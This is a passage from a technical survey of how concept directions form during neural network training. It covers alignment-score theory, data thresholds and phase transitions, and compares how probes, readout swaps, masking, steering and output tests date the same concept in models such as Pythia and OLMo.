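Here f₀ is the overall average, f_S is the shape component and f_C is the colour component. The interaction component, f_SC, separates red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds of item. The shape direction is 2(f_S + f_SC) among red items and 2(f_S − f_SC) among blue ones, so the two directions are identical if f_SC is zero.

The alignment score α is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. If f_S and f_SC are at right angles,

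α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖f_SC‖²/‖f_S‖²

Yang and colleagues call the shape component the signal and the interaction the noise, although a task may well require the interaction.

In the original toy layer with two numbers, f_SC is zero and α is 1. If each activation also has a third number, equal to 1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the others, the shape directions become (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2), ν is 0.25 and α is 0.6. In the version of the toy layer with the blue entries swapped, f_S is zero and α is −1.

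The score affects how well a linear probe carries over from one context to another. Suppose a researcher fits a shape probe to red items, using the difference between their averages, and applies it to blue items after centring those on their own midpoint. If the blue scores are roughly normally distributed,

error ≈ Φ(−α·‖u‖/2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ‖u‖ is the distance between the blue averages and σ is the spread of blue items along the probe. With ‖u‖/2σ = 2, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 9% at α = 0.67 and 50% at α = 0.

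However, transfer can improve without better alignment. If α stayed at 0.67 while the separation doubled, the error would fall from 9% to 0.4%. Centring also matters, because without it the threshold fitted to red items may be in the wrong place for blue ones, and the formula leaves out the resulting errors. Anyone who wants to know when alignment appears should therefore measure the angle as well as the probe's accuracy.

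### How alignment changes during training

The exact solution applies to a linear network with one hidden layer and a readout. Training minimises squared error plus a penalty on large readout weights, and a constant γ sets how weak that penalty is. The inputs and targets have shape and interaction components of their own. Let x_S and x_SC be the strengths of these components in the inputs, y_S and y_SC their strengths in the targets, and a_S and a_SC their strengths in the hidden activations. Strength here is proportional to squared length. For either component m,

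da_m/dt = 2·a_m·x_m·g_m, with g_m = γ·y_m/(1 + γ·a_m)²

As in the earlier equation, growth depends on how much of the component is already there. The factor g_m is the remaining pull from the targets, and it weakens as the network fits that component. The equation for α follows from the difference between the two growth rates:

dα/dt = (1 − α²)·(x_S·g_S − x_SC·g_SC)

So α rises as long as the pull on the shape component, weighted by that component's strength in the inputs, exceeds the pull on the interaction. In a typical supervised task, the weighted pull on the shape component is larger at first. But it fades as the network fits that component, while most of the interaction is still left to learn, so the pull on the interaction eventually becomes larger.

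Late in training, each pull falls with the square of the strength already learned. The two sides balance when a_SC/a_S equals √(ν_x·ν_y), where ν_x = x_SC/x_S and ν_y = y_SC/y_S. This gives the final score:

α_∞ = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.16, the square root of ν_x ν_y is 0.2 and the final α is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The inputs alone have a score of 0.60 and the targets 0.72, so the hidden layer's score ends up between them.

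If either ν is zero, the final α is 1. Labels that specify shape and colour separately have ν_y = 0, which explains why earlier theories of classification predicted perfect alignment. Yang and colleagues note that ν_y can be large in next-token prediction, because each target is a sample from a distribution over possible tokens.

The solution also gives the whole path of training. The following values continue the example with ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.16. The calculation starts with γ·a_S at 0.01 and with the same mixture of components in the hidden activations as in the inputs, which random weights in a wide layer roughly ensure. One unit of time is 1/(2γ·x_S·y_S).

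| Time | Shape target fitted | Interaction target fitted | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 1.7 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| 7 | 50% | 0.3% | 0.993 |
| 22 | 80% | 0.6% | 0.997 |
| 250 | 95% | 57% | 0.87 |
| 1,360 | 98% | 89% | 0.73 |

The direction is nearly right long before it contributes much to the output, since the score reaches 0.90 when the network has fitted only 5% of the shape target. Boursier and Flammarion, in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, describe a related early alignment phase in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights. In their case, the neurons' weights align, rather than differences between average activations.

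α later falls because the network is also learning the interaction, which turns the red and blue shape directions away from each other, even as the network fits shape better at every step. This may be one reason Xu and colleagues saw feature directions keep moving after the features' meanings had settled. It also means a probe can transfer less well late in training even though the loss is still falling.

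Yang and colleagues prove that α overshoots its final value if ν_x·ν_y is below 1 and α starts below that final value. The peak approaches 1 as the initial weights shrink. In the example, raising the initial γ·a_S from 0.01 to 1 lowers the peak from 0.997 to about 0.85. The time spent near perfect alignment grows with the logarithm of 1 over the initial strength, so a network with tiny initial weights could look perfectly aligned throughout a practical training run.

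Depth changes the final value. With L hidden layers, the ratio √(ν_x·ν_y) in the formula becomes

ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1))

so the targets count for more as the network gets deeper. In the example, the final α in the last hidden layer rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.70 with four, and it cannot exceed the targets' 0.72. Within one network, α moves in steps from the inputs' value towards that of the last hidden layer. If the targets are less aligned than the inputs, extra depth lowers α instead. These results assume that each component's gain stays equal across the layers.

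### What the exact solution assumes

The theory assumes that the readout is always optimal for the current activations, but in an ordinary run the readout has to learn too. Yang and colleagues simulated both cases with the same initial hidden weights and found that α and the loss differed between the two cases early in training but were close later. The first few rows of the table, which are the ones relevant to early warning, are therefore the least reliable.

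The other assumption is a symmetry between the four kinds of item. They must be equally common and equally scattered around their averages, and the four components must be at right angles to one another. The inputs, the targets and the initial activations must all have this structure. This excludes data in which most squares are red, or in which the input's shape direction partly overlaps its colour direction. Real text often breaks this assumption because many of its properties occur together, such as a formal tone and long words.

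The theory also covers only two properties with two values each, so it doesn't cover cases such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

### Nonlinear networks and the tests so far

For nonlinear networks, Yang and colleagues analyse a single hidden layer of infinite width. They compare α before and after the nonlinear function, using either erf, a smooth S-shaped curve, or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant between 0 and 1. In both cases,

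α after = A · α before, with A between 0 and 1

so the nonlinearity can weaken alignment but cannot strengthen it.

Networks trained with erf reach roughly the final α that the linear theory predicts. With ReLU, the final α depends much more on the inputs. In a linear network, targets with no interaction guarantee perfect alignment for any inputs. With ReLU, and under some further symmetry conditions, this holds only if ν_x is at most 1. For a leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers, the limit is 9. If the interaction in the inputs is very strong, α before an ordinary ReLU approaches −1, as in the swapped toy layer.

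The closest tests of formation use small image networks trained on pictures of simple 3D objects. In one convolutional network, α rose, then fell and levelled off well below 1. In ResNets with 20 random seeds per setting, larger initial weights lowered α's peak and greater depth raised its final value. In an eight-layer network, α was higher in later layers than in earlier ones. These results are encouraging because they agree with the theory in networks that break most of its assumptions, but the agreement is on the direction of each effect, not its size or timing.

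Yang and colleagues also tested two large open models, DINOv3 for images and Gemma 4 E2B for text. In each, they took the MLP just before the layer of interest and replaced its nonlinear function, GELU, with one that leaves its input unchanged. In DINOv3, this improved or preserved the alignment of shape at every layer. In Gemma, they used 18 concepts, each with 80 pairs of English words and their translations, such as "man" and "hombre". Alignment improved for all 18, and probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17, with an average gain in accuracy of about one percentage point.

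This supports the claim that nonlinearities weaken alignment, although the proof does not cover GELU, and the MLP's output passes through another matrix before it is measured. Both models had finished training, so this is not evidence about how concept directions form.

### A threshold in the number of examples

Linear networks produce abrupt rises because growth feeds on itself. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose another reason, which is that a useful direction may be impossible to distinguish from chance until there is enough data. They study a simplified form of training in which the initial weights are tiny and each layer learns in turn. It works as follows:

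1. Take the current layer's activation z for each of the n training examples, along with its label y, and compute the matrix C = (1/n)·Σ y·z·zᵀ.
2. Keep the eigenvectors of C with the largest positive or negative eigenvalues, along with the direction that correlates best with the label.
3. Project the activations onto these directions, mix the results with random weights and apply a nonlinear function. The output becomes the next layer's input.

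The matrix C resembles a covariance matrix, except that each example is weighted by its label. A direction has a large eigenvalue if squared activity along it predicts the label. A direction with high variance but no relation to the label may therefore not rank highly, though it would in the covariance matrix.

Because C comes from a finite sample, some directions will seem predictive by chance. Let ρ be the true strength of the best remaining direction, measured over all possible data, and let τ(n) be the largest chance error among the candidates. The direction emerges when ρ is much larger than τ(n), and Dandi and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors,

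τ(n) ≲ r·√(D/n)

Here r is the typical scale of the candidates that cause the most noise, and D is roughly the number of independent directions the layer still has to search. If ρ = 0.1, r = 1 and D = 500, the noise bound drops below the signal at n = 50,000, so reliable learning needs considerably more examples than that. If an earlier layer has reduced D to 50, the bound drops below the signal at n = 5,000.

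They also use this to explain why depth helps. In an artificial task with d inputs and about √d hidden variables, the method needs on the order of d^2.5 examples, while a method with fixed features needs at least d⁴. For d = 100, this is the difference between 100,000 and 100 million examples. In their simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error fell near the predicted number of examples, and the informative eigenvalues separated from the rest at around the same number.

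The evidence from real data is narrower. Dandi and colleagues report that individual directions emerged near the predicted sample sizes in a task of distinguishing animals from vehicles in small photographs. Their method also matched early layer-by-layer gradient descent on this task and did better when data and training time were scarce. The method is therefore a plausible model of early learning, but ordinary training updates all the layers together.

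### Jumps in the Bayesian picture

Some theoretical models explain the abrupt appearance of concept directions without tracking how the weights change during training. They treat the trained weights as a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that favours weights that fit the data and are plausible under a prior. Gradient descent with a suitable amount of added noise produces such draws if it runs for long enough.

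*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) applies this approach to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. The network's features stay fixed when it has infinitely many hidden units, but for a finite number, the theory predicts a transition at which the network abruptly aligns with the function it has to learn. The weights have no preferred direction before the transition, but hidden units have large weights along a useful direction after it.

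The model underestimates how well networks generalise after the transition. In *Weight Anisotropy in Mean-Field Theory*, Göring, Mingard and colleagues attribute this error to the model tracking only average weights. They let the spread of the weights differ between input coordinates, so that a few relevant coordinates can stand out. With this change, the model reproduces the sharp transitions of finite networks.

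A transition can be sharp without being a jump. Let w be a layer's weight along the useful direction, and suppose that the most probable w minimises a cost that depends on a parameter g, such as the amount of data. Two textbook costs behave very differently:

- For (1 − g)w² + w⁴, the best w is 0 until g = 1 and then grows continuously, reaching 0.1 at g = 1.02. Physicists call this a second-order transition.
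- For w² − g·w⁴ + w⁶, the best w is 0 until g = 2, where it jumps to 1. This is a first-order transition.

In the jump case, w = 0 remains a local minimum even when a much larger weight would be better. A network can therefore stay there for a long time, which resembles the delay in grokking. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) argues that grokking is a transition of this kind.

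Ziyin and Ueda (2022) complicate that picture in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. They proved that the competition between prediction error and model complexity gives a second-order transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in networks with more. The two results come from different models, so the number of layers alone does not determine whether a concept direction should grow gradually or jump. Fuming Yang's alarm also relies on a loss of symmetry, a pitchfork instability, but it occurs among the cluster centres of a separate probe rather than in the network's own weights.

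The grokking paper proposes, as future work, monitoring the weights, or the weighted sums they produce, for outliers along the main eigenvectors of the kernel (a matrix of similarities between examples). A few unusual units might show that a jump is near while the average still looks unchanged.

### From theory to a training step

Only the linear theories make a prediction in units of training time. In the network that Yang and colleagues solve, the time needed to reach a given shape strength is

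t = [F(γ·a_S) − F(γ·a_S at the start)] / (2γ·x_S·y_S), with F(a) = a²/2 + 2a + ln a

For small steps of plain gradient descent, t is the step size times the number of steps. The network in the table fits half of the shape target after 7.1 units of time. If 2γ·x_S·y_S is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, this takes about 1,400 steps. A researcher could calculate this number before training and compare it with the run.

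The calculation needs shape and colour labels to compute x_S and y_S, so it can predict when a known concept will form but cannot be used to find an unknown one. The published tests on image networks compared peak and final scores, not when concepts formed. The calculation is harder to apply to language models, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's update and engineers usually vary the step size during training.

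The filtering criterion predicts how many examples a network needs to learn a direction. Even in a run that uses each example only once, that number can't be converted directly into training steps. C averages over examples that have all passed through the same earlier layers, but those layers keep changing in a real run. A better test of the criterion would be to train many networks on datasets of different sizes and check which ones eventually learn the direction.

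The Bayesian models have the same limitation, because they describe where training settles for a given amount of data and noise. If the transition is first-order, even a correct prediction of the amount of data and noise at which it occurs would leave it uncertain when the transition happens during training, because the wait depends on random noise and can differ between runs with identical settings.

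## How probes, outputs and interventions date the same concept differently

At step 512 of training, Pythia-6.9B chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", but a linear probe on its activations could tell singular subjects from plural ones 93% of the time. A probe would therefore give an earlier date for when the model learned grammatical number than a test of its output would.

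These figures come from *Learning to Read Out*, which treats the disagreement as something to explain. A concept can become readable, used, expressed in the output and steerable at four widely separated points in training. It is steerable when adding its direction changes the output as intended.

### What to compare a probe with

A probe's accuracy may come from what the network has learned, from the inputs, or from the probe's own fitting. Several comparisons help separate these sources.

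Probing the untrained network measures how much was readable before any learning. In one task from *Learning to Read Out*, the model has to name the recipient in a short story where Lisa hands Jane a ring. At step 0, a probe was already 92% accurate at telling whether the recipient was the first or second person mentioned, so its near-perfect score later is weak evidence of learning. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) also compares probe scores with and without training, for two properties of geometric constraints in eight language models. Probes scored about 0.7 out of 1 on both properties after training, but training had added 0.17 to 0.22 to the score for one and only 0.04 to 0.05 for the other.

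Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can learn by itself. Shuffling the labels across examples tests whether the probe can fit noise. A control task is stricter, because it gives each word a random label and keeps that label whenever the word recurs, so a probe can succeed by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 85% on the real task and 55% on the control is better evidence than one that scores 90% and 75%, because its selectivity is 30 points rather than 15. Lee and colleagues describe this comparison as a way to separate what the representation contributes from what a powerful probe could learn anyway.

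A researcher can also fit the same classifier to a list of the words in each prompt. If this word-list classifier does as well as the probe, the network may have added nothing. In the agreement tests, the word-list classifier stayed near chance because the nouns in the test prompts never appeared in the training prompts.

Keeping the nouns separate is one way to test on held-out contexts, but it is easy to leave some overlap. For questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the researchers put each pair of numbers in either the training set or the test set, but individual numbers appeared in both. The probe scored 86% on the untrained network, probably because it had learned a value for each number. Its perfect score at the end of training therefore does not show that the model compares numbers.

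Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, show how hard such cues can be to remove. Each direction runs from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. Even in the untrained network, these directions rank harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, because the two sets use different words. Rewriting the test prompts with other vocabulary lowers some of the early scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance, but the scores for violence and privacy stay near the maximum. The untrained network scores near chance only when each harmless prompt keeps the sentence structure of a harmful one and replaces the dangerous content.

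A probe can pass all these checks and still mislead about a concept's format, which can make it date the concept too early. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough layer of random features. It recommends also testing whether a probe transfers between conditions, which is close to what Yang and colleagues' alignment score measures. A linear probe can also date a concept too late, because superposition can defeat it even when the representation is linear. Lee and colleagues describe a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure better than comparable linear ones in several languages.

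### Reading one activation with several readouts

A language model's score for a token v is h·w_v, where h is the last activation and w_v is the token's row in the readout. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δ(h·w_v) = Δh·w_v + h·Δw_v + Δh·Δw_v

The first term comes from the change in the activation, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changes together. Measuring the output gives only the sum of the three terms.

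Suppose the activation h is (1, 2), and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, −1). The dot product of h and this difference is −1, so the model gives "is" a higher score than "are". If the difference between the rows later becomes (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and "are" gets the higher score, even though h is the same.

*Learning to Read Out* isolates the readout's contribution by decoding an activation from one checkpoint with the readout from another. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" under its own readout but with "are" under the final one. Across 320 similar prompts, the final readout raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. When the researchers rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%. A rotation keeps the rows in the same arrangement relative to one another, so the gain must depend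 on where the final readout's directions point.

The clearest evidence of a delay comes from comparing probes with the model's output at each checkpoint. The output scores below are the share of prompts on which the model scored the right word higher than one wrong alternative.

| Model and example | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
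| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% |

In both models, a probe could detect subject number before the output showed it. For the pronouns, the probe and the output improved together, so the delay isn't universal. Its length is also unclear, because in the first two rows the output had already improved by step 1,000, and Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

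The evidence that a slow readout causes the delay is mixed. The researchers also decoded Pythia-6.9B's step-512 activations with readouts from other checkpoints, excluding the final one. Even the best of these readouts stayed at chance on subject number, so the activations also had to change before any of them could express it.

A later readout did help predict the next token of ordinary text. The readout from step 1,000 lowered Pythia-1B's average loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms) on activations from step 256, and by 0.15 on those from step 512. But the large gain came mostly from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data, which is about 97% English. English made up only 2.3% of the test. On that English text, the best available readout lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout raised the step-256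 loss by 0.73.

Some gaps last until the end of training. In the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, a probe could always read the subject's number from sentences like the one about the author and the senators, but the model ranked the right verb first only 75% of the time, even in a lenient test with two candidates. The right verb was never its top choice from its whole vocabulary. A concept that counts as expressed in a two-word test may therefore not yet appear in the text the model writes.

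### The readout's own timetable

To find out when the readout changes, the researchers fitted a crosscoder to its weights. It resembles the activation crosscoders described earlier, but it needs no text because its inputs are the rows of the readout at 32 checkpoints. It rebuilds the row of token v at checkpoint t as

row(v, t) ≈ Σ_f a_f(v, t)·D_f(t) + b(t)

Here D_f(t) is the direction of feature f at checkpoint t, and b(t) is a constant. As in an activation crosscoder, the checkpoints share one code for each token. The activity a_f(v, t) equals token v's code for feature f if that code times the length of D_f(t) exceeds a learned threshold, and is zero otherwise. The crosscoders explained 81–92% of the variance in the rows and used about 1–2% of their features for each row.

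The researchers combined six measures of change, such as how far the directions rotate, into one score that is high only when several of them rise together. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score stood out most between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. To test whether this was a coincidence, they shifted each measure independently in time and recalculated the score. The evidence against coincidence was strong for the two smaller models (p = 0.005) and weaker for the largest (p = 0.04). OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a different design and training recipe, also changed most in the first few percent of training, but its score during that period did not stand out from the scores of the shifted versions (p = 0.12).

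The readout of Pythia-160M became more organised at about the same time. Probes were fitted to its rows to recognise 35 categories from the dictionary WordNet, such as nouns for animals. Their median accuracy rose from 50% to 87% as the model trained, and 33 categories made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. For one category, the result again depended on how the words were split, with accuracy above chance only when variants of the same word could appear in both the training and test sets.

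A few of the readout's features can account for a grammatical choice. Decoding step-1,000 activations with the crosscoder's version of the final readout gave 90% accuracy on subject–verb agreement. Removing eight features lowered accuracy to 49%, and keeping only those eight raised it to 94%. The same method found no small set of features for naming the recipient in the ring story.

This window overlaps the period around step 1,000 when Ge and colleagues saw many activation features begin to form. If a Pythia model's output jumps at that time, we can't tell from the output alone whether new features formed, the readout improved, or the two became aligned.

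### Changing how fast the readout learns

The researchers then trained three small models of 31 million parameters, starting from the same weights and using the same data in the same order. The models differed only in the learning rate of the readout, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the base value. At each checkpoint, the researchers compared a probe with the model's output on a simple property, how common the next token is.

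| Readout learning rate | Median step at which readout features peaked | Probe's lead over the output closed by | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | step 2,048 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 64 | step 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | step 1,024 | 3.369 |

The readout developed sooner when it learned faster. Early in training, the probe's lead was largest in the 0.25× run and smallest in the 4× run. At step 128, the loss in the 4× run was 1.20 nats lower than in the base run, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end of training. Someone comparing the models early on could easily have mistaken a faster readout for a better model.

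Readout swaps gave the same ordering. In the 0.25× run, the step-512 readout lowered the loss on step-256 activations by 0.91 nats, while in the 4× run each checkpoint's own readout worked best. A fourth run halved the warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate gradually rises, and the features still peaked at the same checkpoint. This makes it less likely that warm-up sets the timing in Pythia, where warm-up ends inside the reorganisation window.

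The researchers trained each of these models only once and fitted three crosscoders to each run, which measures how much crosscoders vary but not how much training runs vary. The consistent ordering makes an effect on timing plausible, but the size of that effect in larger models is unknown. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in the small models and about 10% in Pythia-1B. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the activations, because the gradients that train the rest of the network pass through the readout.

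A model can also change how it uses information after its main training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In tests on the authorship of texts, probes transferred between the two versions with little loss. Copying the activations for the text itself from one version of OLMo 2 to the other, at any layer, did not change its answers. A model's behaviour can therefore change late while its information about the input stays much the same.

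### Why a readable property may go unused

In the toy layer described earlier, the first number gives the shape and the second gives the colour. If the later layers multiply the second number by zero, a probe can still read colour perfectly, but deleting the number doesn't change the network's output. Real networks also carry unused information, because many properties of a token are readable from the start and training puts little pressure on the network to erase the harmless ones.

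Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how much of an activation a network needs for different purposes. They studied seven language models at eight checkpoints each. At each checkpoint and layer, they:

1. split the activations into a set of candidate directions, using four standard methods in turn;
2. gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1, which together form a mask;
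3. adjusted the mask to preserve a chosen target while paying a penalty for every direction kept;
4. put the masked activations back into the network and tested it on new text.

The table gives typical results for the four targets.

| What the mask had to preserve | Share of the candidate budget kept | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.37 |
| What a fitted linear map could pass directly to the model's output layer | 83.4% | 0.47 |
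| The network's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 |
| What was needed to rebuild the final checkpoint's activation | 28.6% | 2.68 |

The masks fitted to the network's predictions kept less than a tenth as much as those fitted to the activations. Their error in reconstructing the activations equaled 96% of the variance, yet the predictions barely changed. Most of the variation in these activations evidently had little effect on the next token.

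Bernas and colleagues explain this with an approximation for small errors:

change in predictions ≈ ½ × curvature × squared error

The curvature measures how strongly the later layers respond to an error in a given direction. A squared error of 4 in a direction with curvature 0.01 changes the predictions by 0.02, while a squared error of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10 changes them by 0.5. A reconstruction score counts the first error as 40 times larger, even though it changes the predictions much less. For the same reason, a direction with high variance or a good probe score may have little effect on the output.

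The 6.6% figure is not a reliable measure of the share of an activation that the network uses. All four targets had the same penalty even though their losses are on different scales, so the penalty may have been harsher for some. In 93% of the matched comparisons, the smaller mask also did more damage. The masks show that some directions are sufficient, but the network may still use the others, because a direction can be dispensable when another one carries the same information.

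The results also don't show when any particular concept came into use. Bernas and colleagues split the activations afresh at each checkpoint without matching directions between checkpoints, and they warn against treating their curves as onset times. The overall trend also differed between models, with the masks disturbing predictions more at later checkpoints in Pythia and less at later checkpoints in EuroBERT-210M.

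To follow named concepts, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive the loss is to each concept's directions. They fitted probes at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B and took the subspace that each probe reads. They then calculated π, the share of the loss's squared gradient that lies in this subspace. A random subspace with k of the layer's d dimensions would capture k/d on average, so they define

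engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

Concept Energy is the engagement for the real concept minus the engagement for a control task. With k = 8 and d = 2,048, a random subspace captures about 0.4% of the squared gradient. A subspace that captures 1.6% has an engagement of 2. If the engagement for the control task is 0.5, the Concept Energy is 1.5.

Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of 12 linguistic concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. For several concepts, it later fell while the probe's score stayed high, which again shows that a concept can remain readable when the loss is less sensitive to it. But the comparison favours an early date for Concept Energy, because it uses that measure's first peak and the probe's steepest improvement. High Concept Energy also shows only that moving the activation in the concept's directions would change the loss,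 not that the network relies on the concept.

### When steering starts to work

Steering experiments have produced very different dates. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for when adding an emotion's direction begins to change a model's replies. Their method, the Intervention Detector, compares activations for pairs of short scenarios, such as an angry one and a sad one, and takes the main axis along which the pairs differ as the emotion's direction. They added this direction to the activations of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, at checkpoints 15,000 steps apart.

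Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply, although the model could already write angrily when prompted before then. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and gave unclear results even at the end of training. In a separate test on four sets of exam-style questions, steering towards correct answers began to raise accuracy between 65% and 99% of the way through training.

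Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found directions that could steer OLMo 3 7B after only 0.22% of its training. They asked the model to continue stories about characters with and without a trait, such as being evil, and kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended behaviour. The persona vector was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text. The effect of the evil vector levelled off early in training, while humour was still barely steerable at the end.

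Much of the gap between 68% and 0.22% probably comes from differences in method. She and colleagues used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, but activation sizes can change greatly during training, so a strength that suits a late checkpoint may be wrong for an early one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled the strength to the size of the activations. The evaluations also differed. She and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue and had ChatGPT rate the replies, using the finished chat model's steered reply as the example of a perfect 10. This may have favoured late checkpoints that already wrote like the finished model. The two groups also studied different models and mostly different traits.

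Researchers can calculate a persona vector only after the model writes coherent text that shows the trait, so this method cannot detect a trait that is steerable but not yet expressed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore call their early dates conservative.

A direction may also keep changing long after it can first steer the model. The earliest persona vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished chat model. Harmfulness directions from the same model were less reliable. The earliest ones made the chat model incoherent, and rescaling them did not reliably control whether it refused requests. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had small but predictable effects. One likely reason is that the harmfulness directions compare two existing sets of prompts with different vocabulary, while persona vectors come from text the model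 has written itself. The earliest harmfulness directions may therefore have mostly captured wording.

A negative result is also hard to interpret because steering can fail at one layer and work at another. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the readout of five finished models to their intermediate activations. Steering worked better when this readout was better at picking out the concept, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 groups of concepts. In a demonstration on two models, steering at the recommended layer changed the output, but steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. If the same relationship holds during training, a concept could become steerable partly because the readout has changed, and a researcher who tests only one layer could date the concept too late.

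### Abilities that prompts do not yet reach

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) found that steering could make image generators produce an unseen combination of concepts before ordinary prompts could. The generators had trained on large red, large blue and small red circles, and the unseen combination was small blue circles.

Steering produced the right images from about step 6,000, as did exaggerating the colour in the prompt. Ordinary prompts worked from about step 8,000 in some of the five runs and never worked in the others.

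To find out what earlier checkpoints were missing, the researchers gave them the prompt-processing module from the finished model. Where ordinary prompts worked in the finished model, this transplant made them work from about the same training step as the interventions. The earlier checkpoints therefore mainly lacked a working prompt module. The test resembles a readout swap, but at the input end of the network.

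A test on photographs of faces gave a similar result. Ordinary prompts for women wearing hats, a combination absent from training, still failed after 2 million steps, but interventions could produce them. The experiments show that steering can work before ordinary prompting does, whereas CrystalCoder could express anger before anyone could steer it to do so. The main experiments used simple shapes and only a few concepts, so they do not show how often large models have abilities that ordinary prompts fail to elicit.

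### What each test dates

A researcher who reports when a concept emerged should therefore name the test they used. The table also includes the two narrower tests, loss sensitivity and readout swaps.

| Test | What it dates | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | When a linear classifier can read the concept | Word cues and memorised labels can make the date too early. Curved or superposed formats can make it too late. |
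| Removing or masking directions | When the network's output depends on them | Duplicate information can hide their use. Unnatural activations can cause damage that looks like use. |
| Sensitivity of the loss | When small changes along the concept's directions affect the loss | The network may not yet rely on the concept. The result inherits any error in the probe's directions. |
| Steering | When adding a direction changes the output as intended | A poor direction, strength or layer can hide the effect. Some methods need a model that already writes coherently. |
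| Readout swap | When another checkpoint's readout could express the concept | The result depends on which readouts are available and how they are oriented. |
| Output on ordinary inputs | When the network expresses the concept | It misses information that the readout or the prompt does not reach. A two-word test gives an earlier date than a test on the whole vocabulary. |

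## What makes detection live, and how to score it

On a course page about training dynamics, Bau Lab asks students to apply a probe for puns to saved checkpoints of the language model OLMo and note when the probe's accuracy passes 70% or 90%. This is a reasonable way of finding when a concept appeared in hindsight, but it could not have detected the concept while the model was still training, because the students build the probe on the fully trained model.

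### A rule that cannot use the future

Statisticians define a real-time alarm as a stopping time, which means that whether it goes off at time t may depend only on the observations X₁, …, X_t (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). In training, X_t is whatever the researcher measures at step t, such as activations, weights or the loss.

Fixing the rule beforehand includes fixing its threshold, because almost any rising curve can look like an early warning if the threshold is chosen afterwards. Suppose test accuracy jumps at step 5,000 and another measure reached 0.37 at step 4,000. A researcher who then picks 0.37 as the threshold gets a lead time of 1,000 steps, but only because they already knew when the jump happened.

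Running a probe during training is therefore not enough to make detection live. The probe's direction may come from the finished network, or the researcher may have chosen the concept because the finished network turned out to represent it. Thresholds such as "half the final accuracy" also depend on later information, as do dates based on a curve's peak, which is recognisable only once the curve has fallen.

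Live detection can use knowledge from earlier runs. If a researcher sets a threshold using ten finished runs and applies it unchanged to an eleventh, detection on the eleventh run is live.

Whether a method needs labels is a separate question:

| | Live | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | Refit a probe for singular and plural every 100 steps, and raise an alarm when its accuracy on held-out words first passes 80% | Find the step at which that accuracy rose fastest |
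| Without labels | Raise an alarm when the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix first passes a preset limit | Plot that eigenvalue after the run and mark the bend nearest to the jump in test accuracy |

A live probe can only detect concepts that someone has labeled. A label-free alarm, such as one based on Fuming Yang's precision ratio, could respond to a concept nobody had labeled, but someone would still have to work out what had changed.

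### Progress measures that needed the finished network

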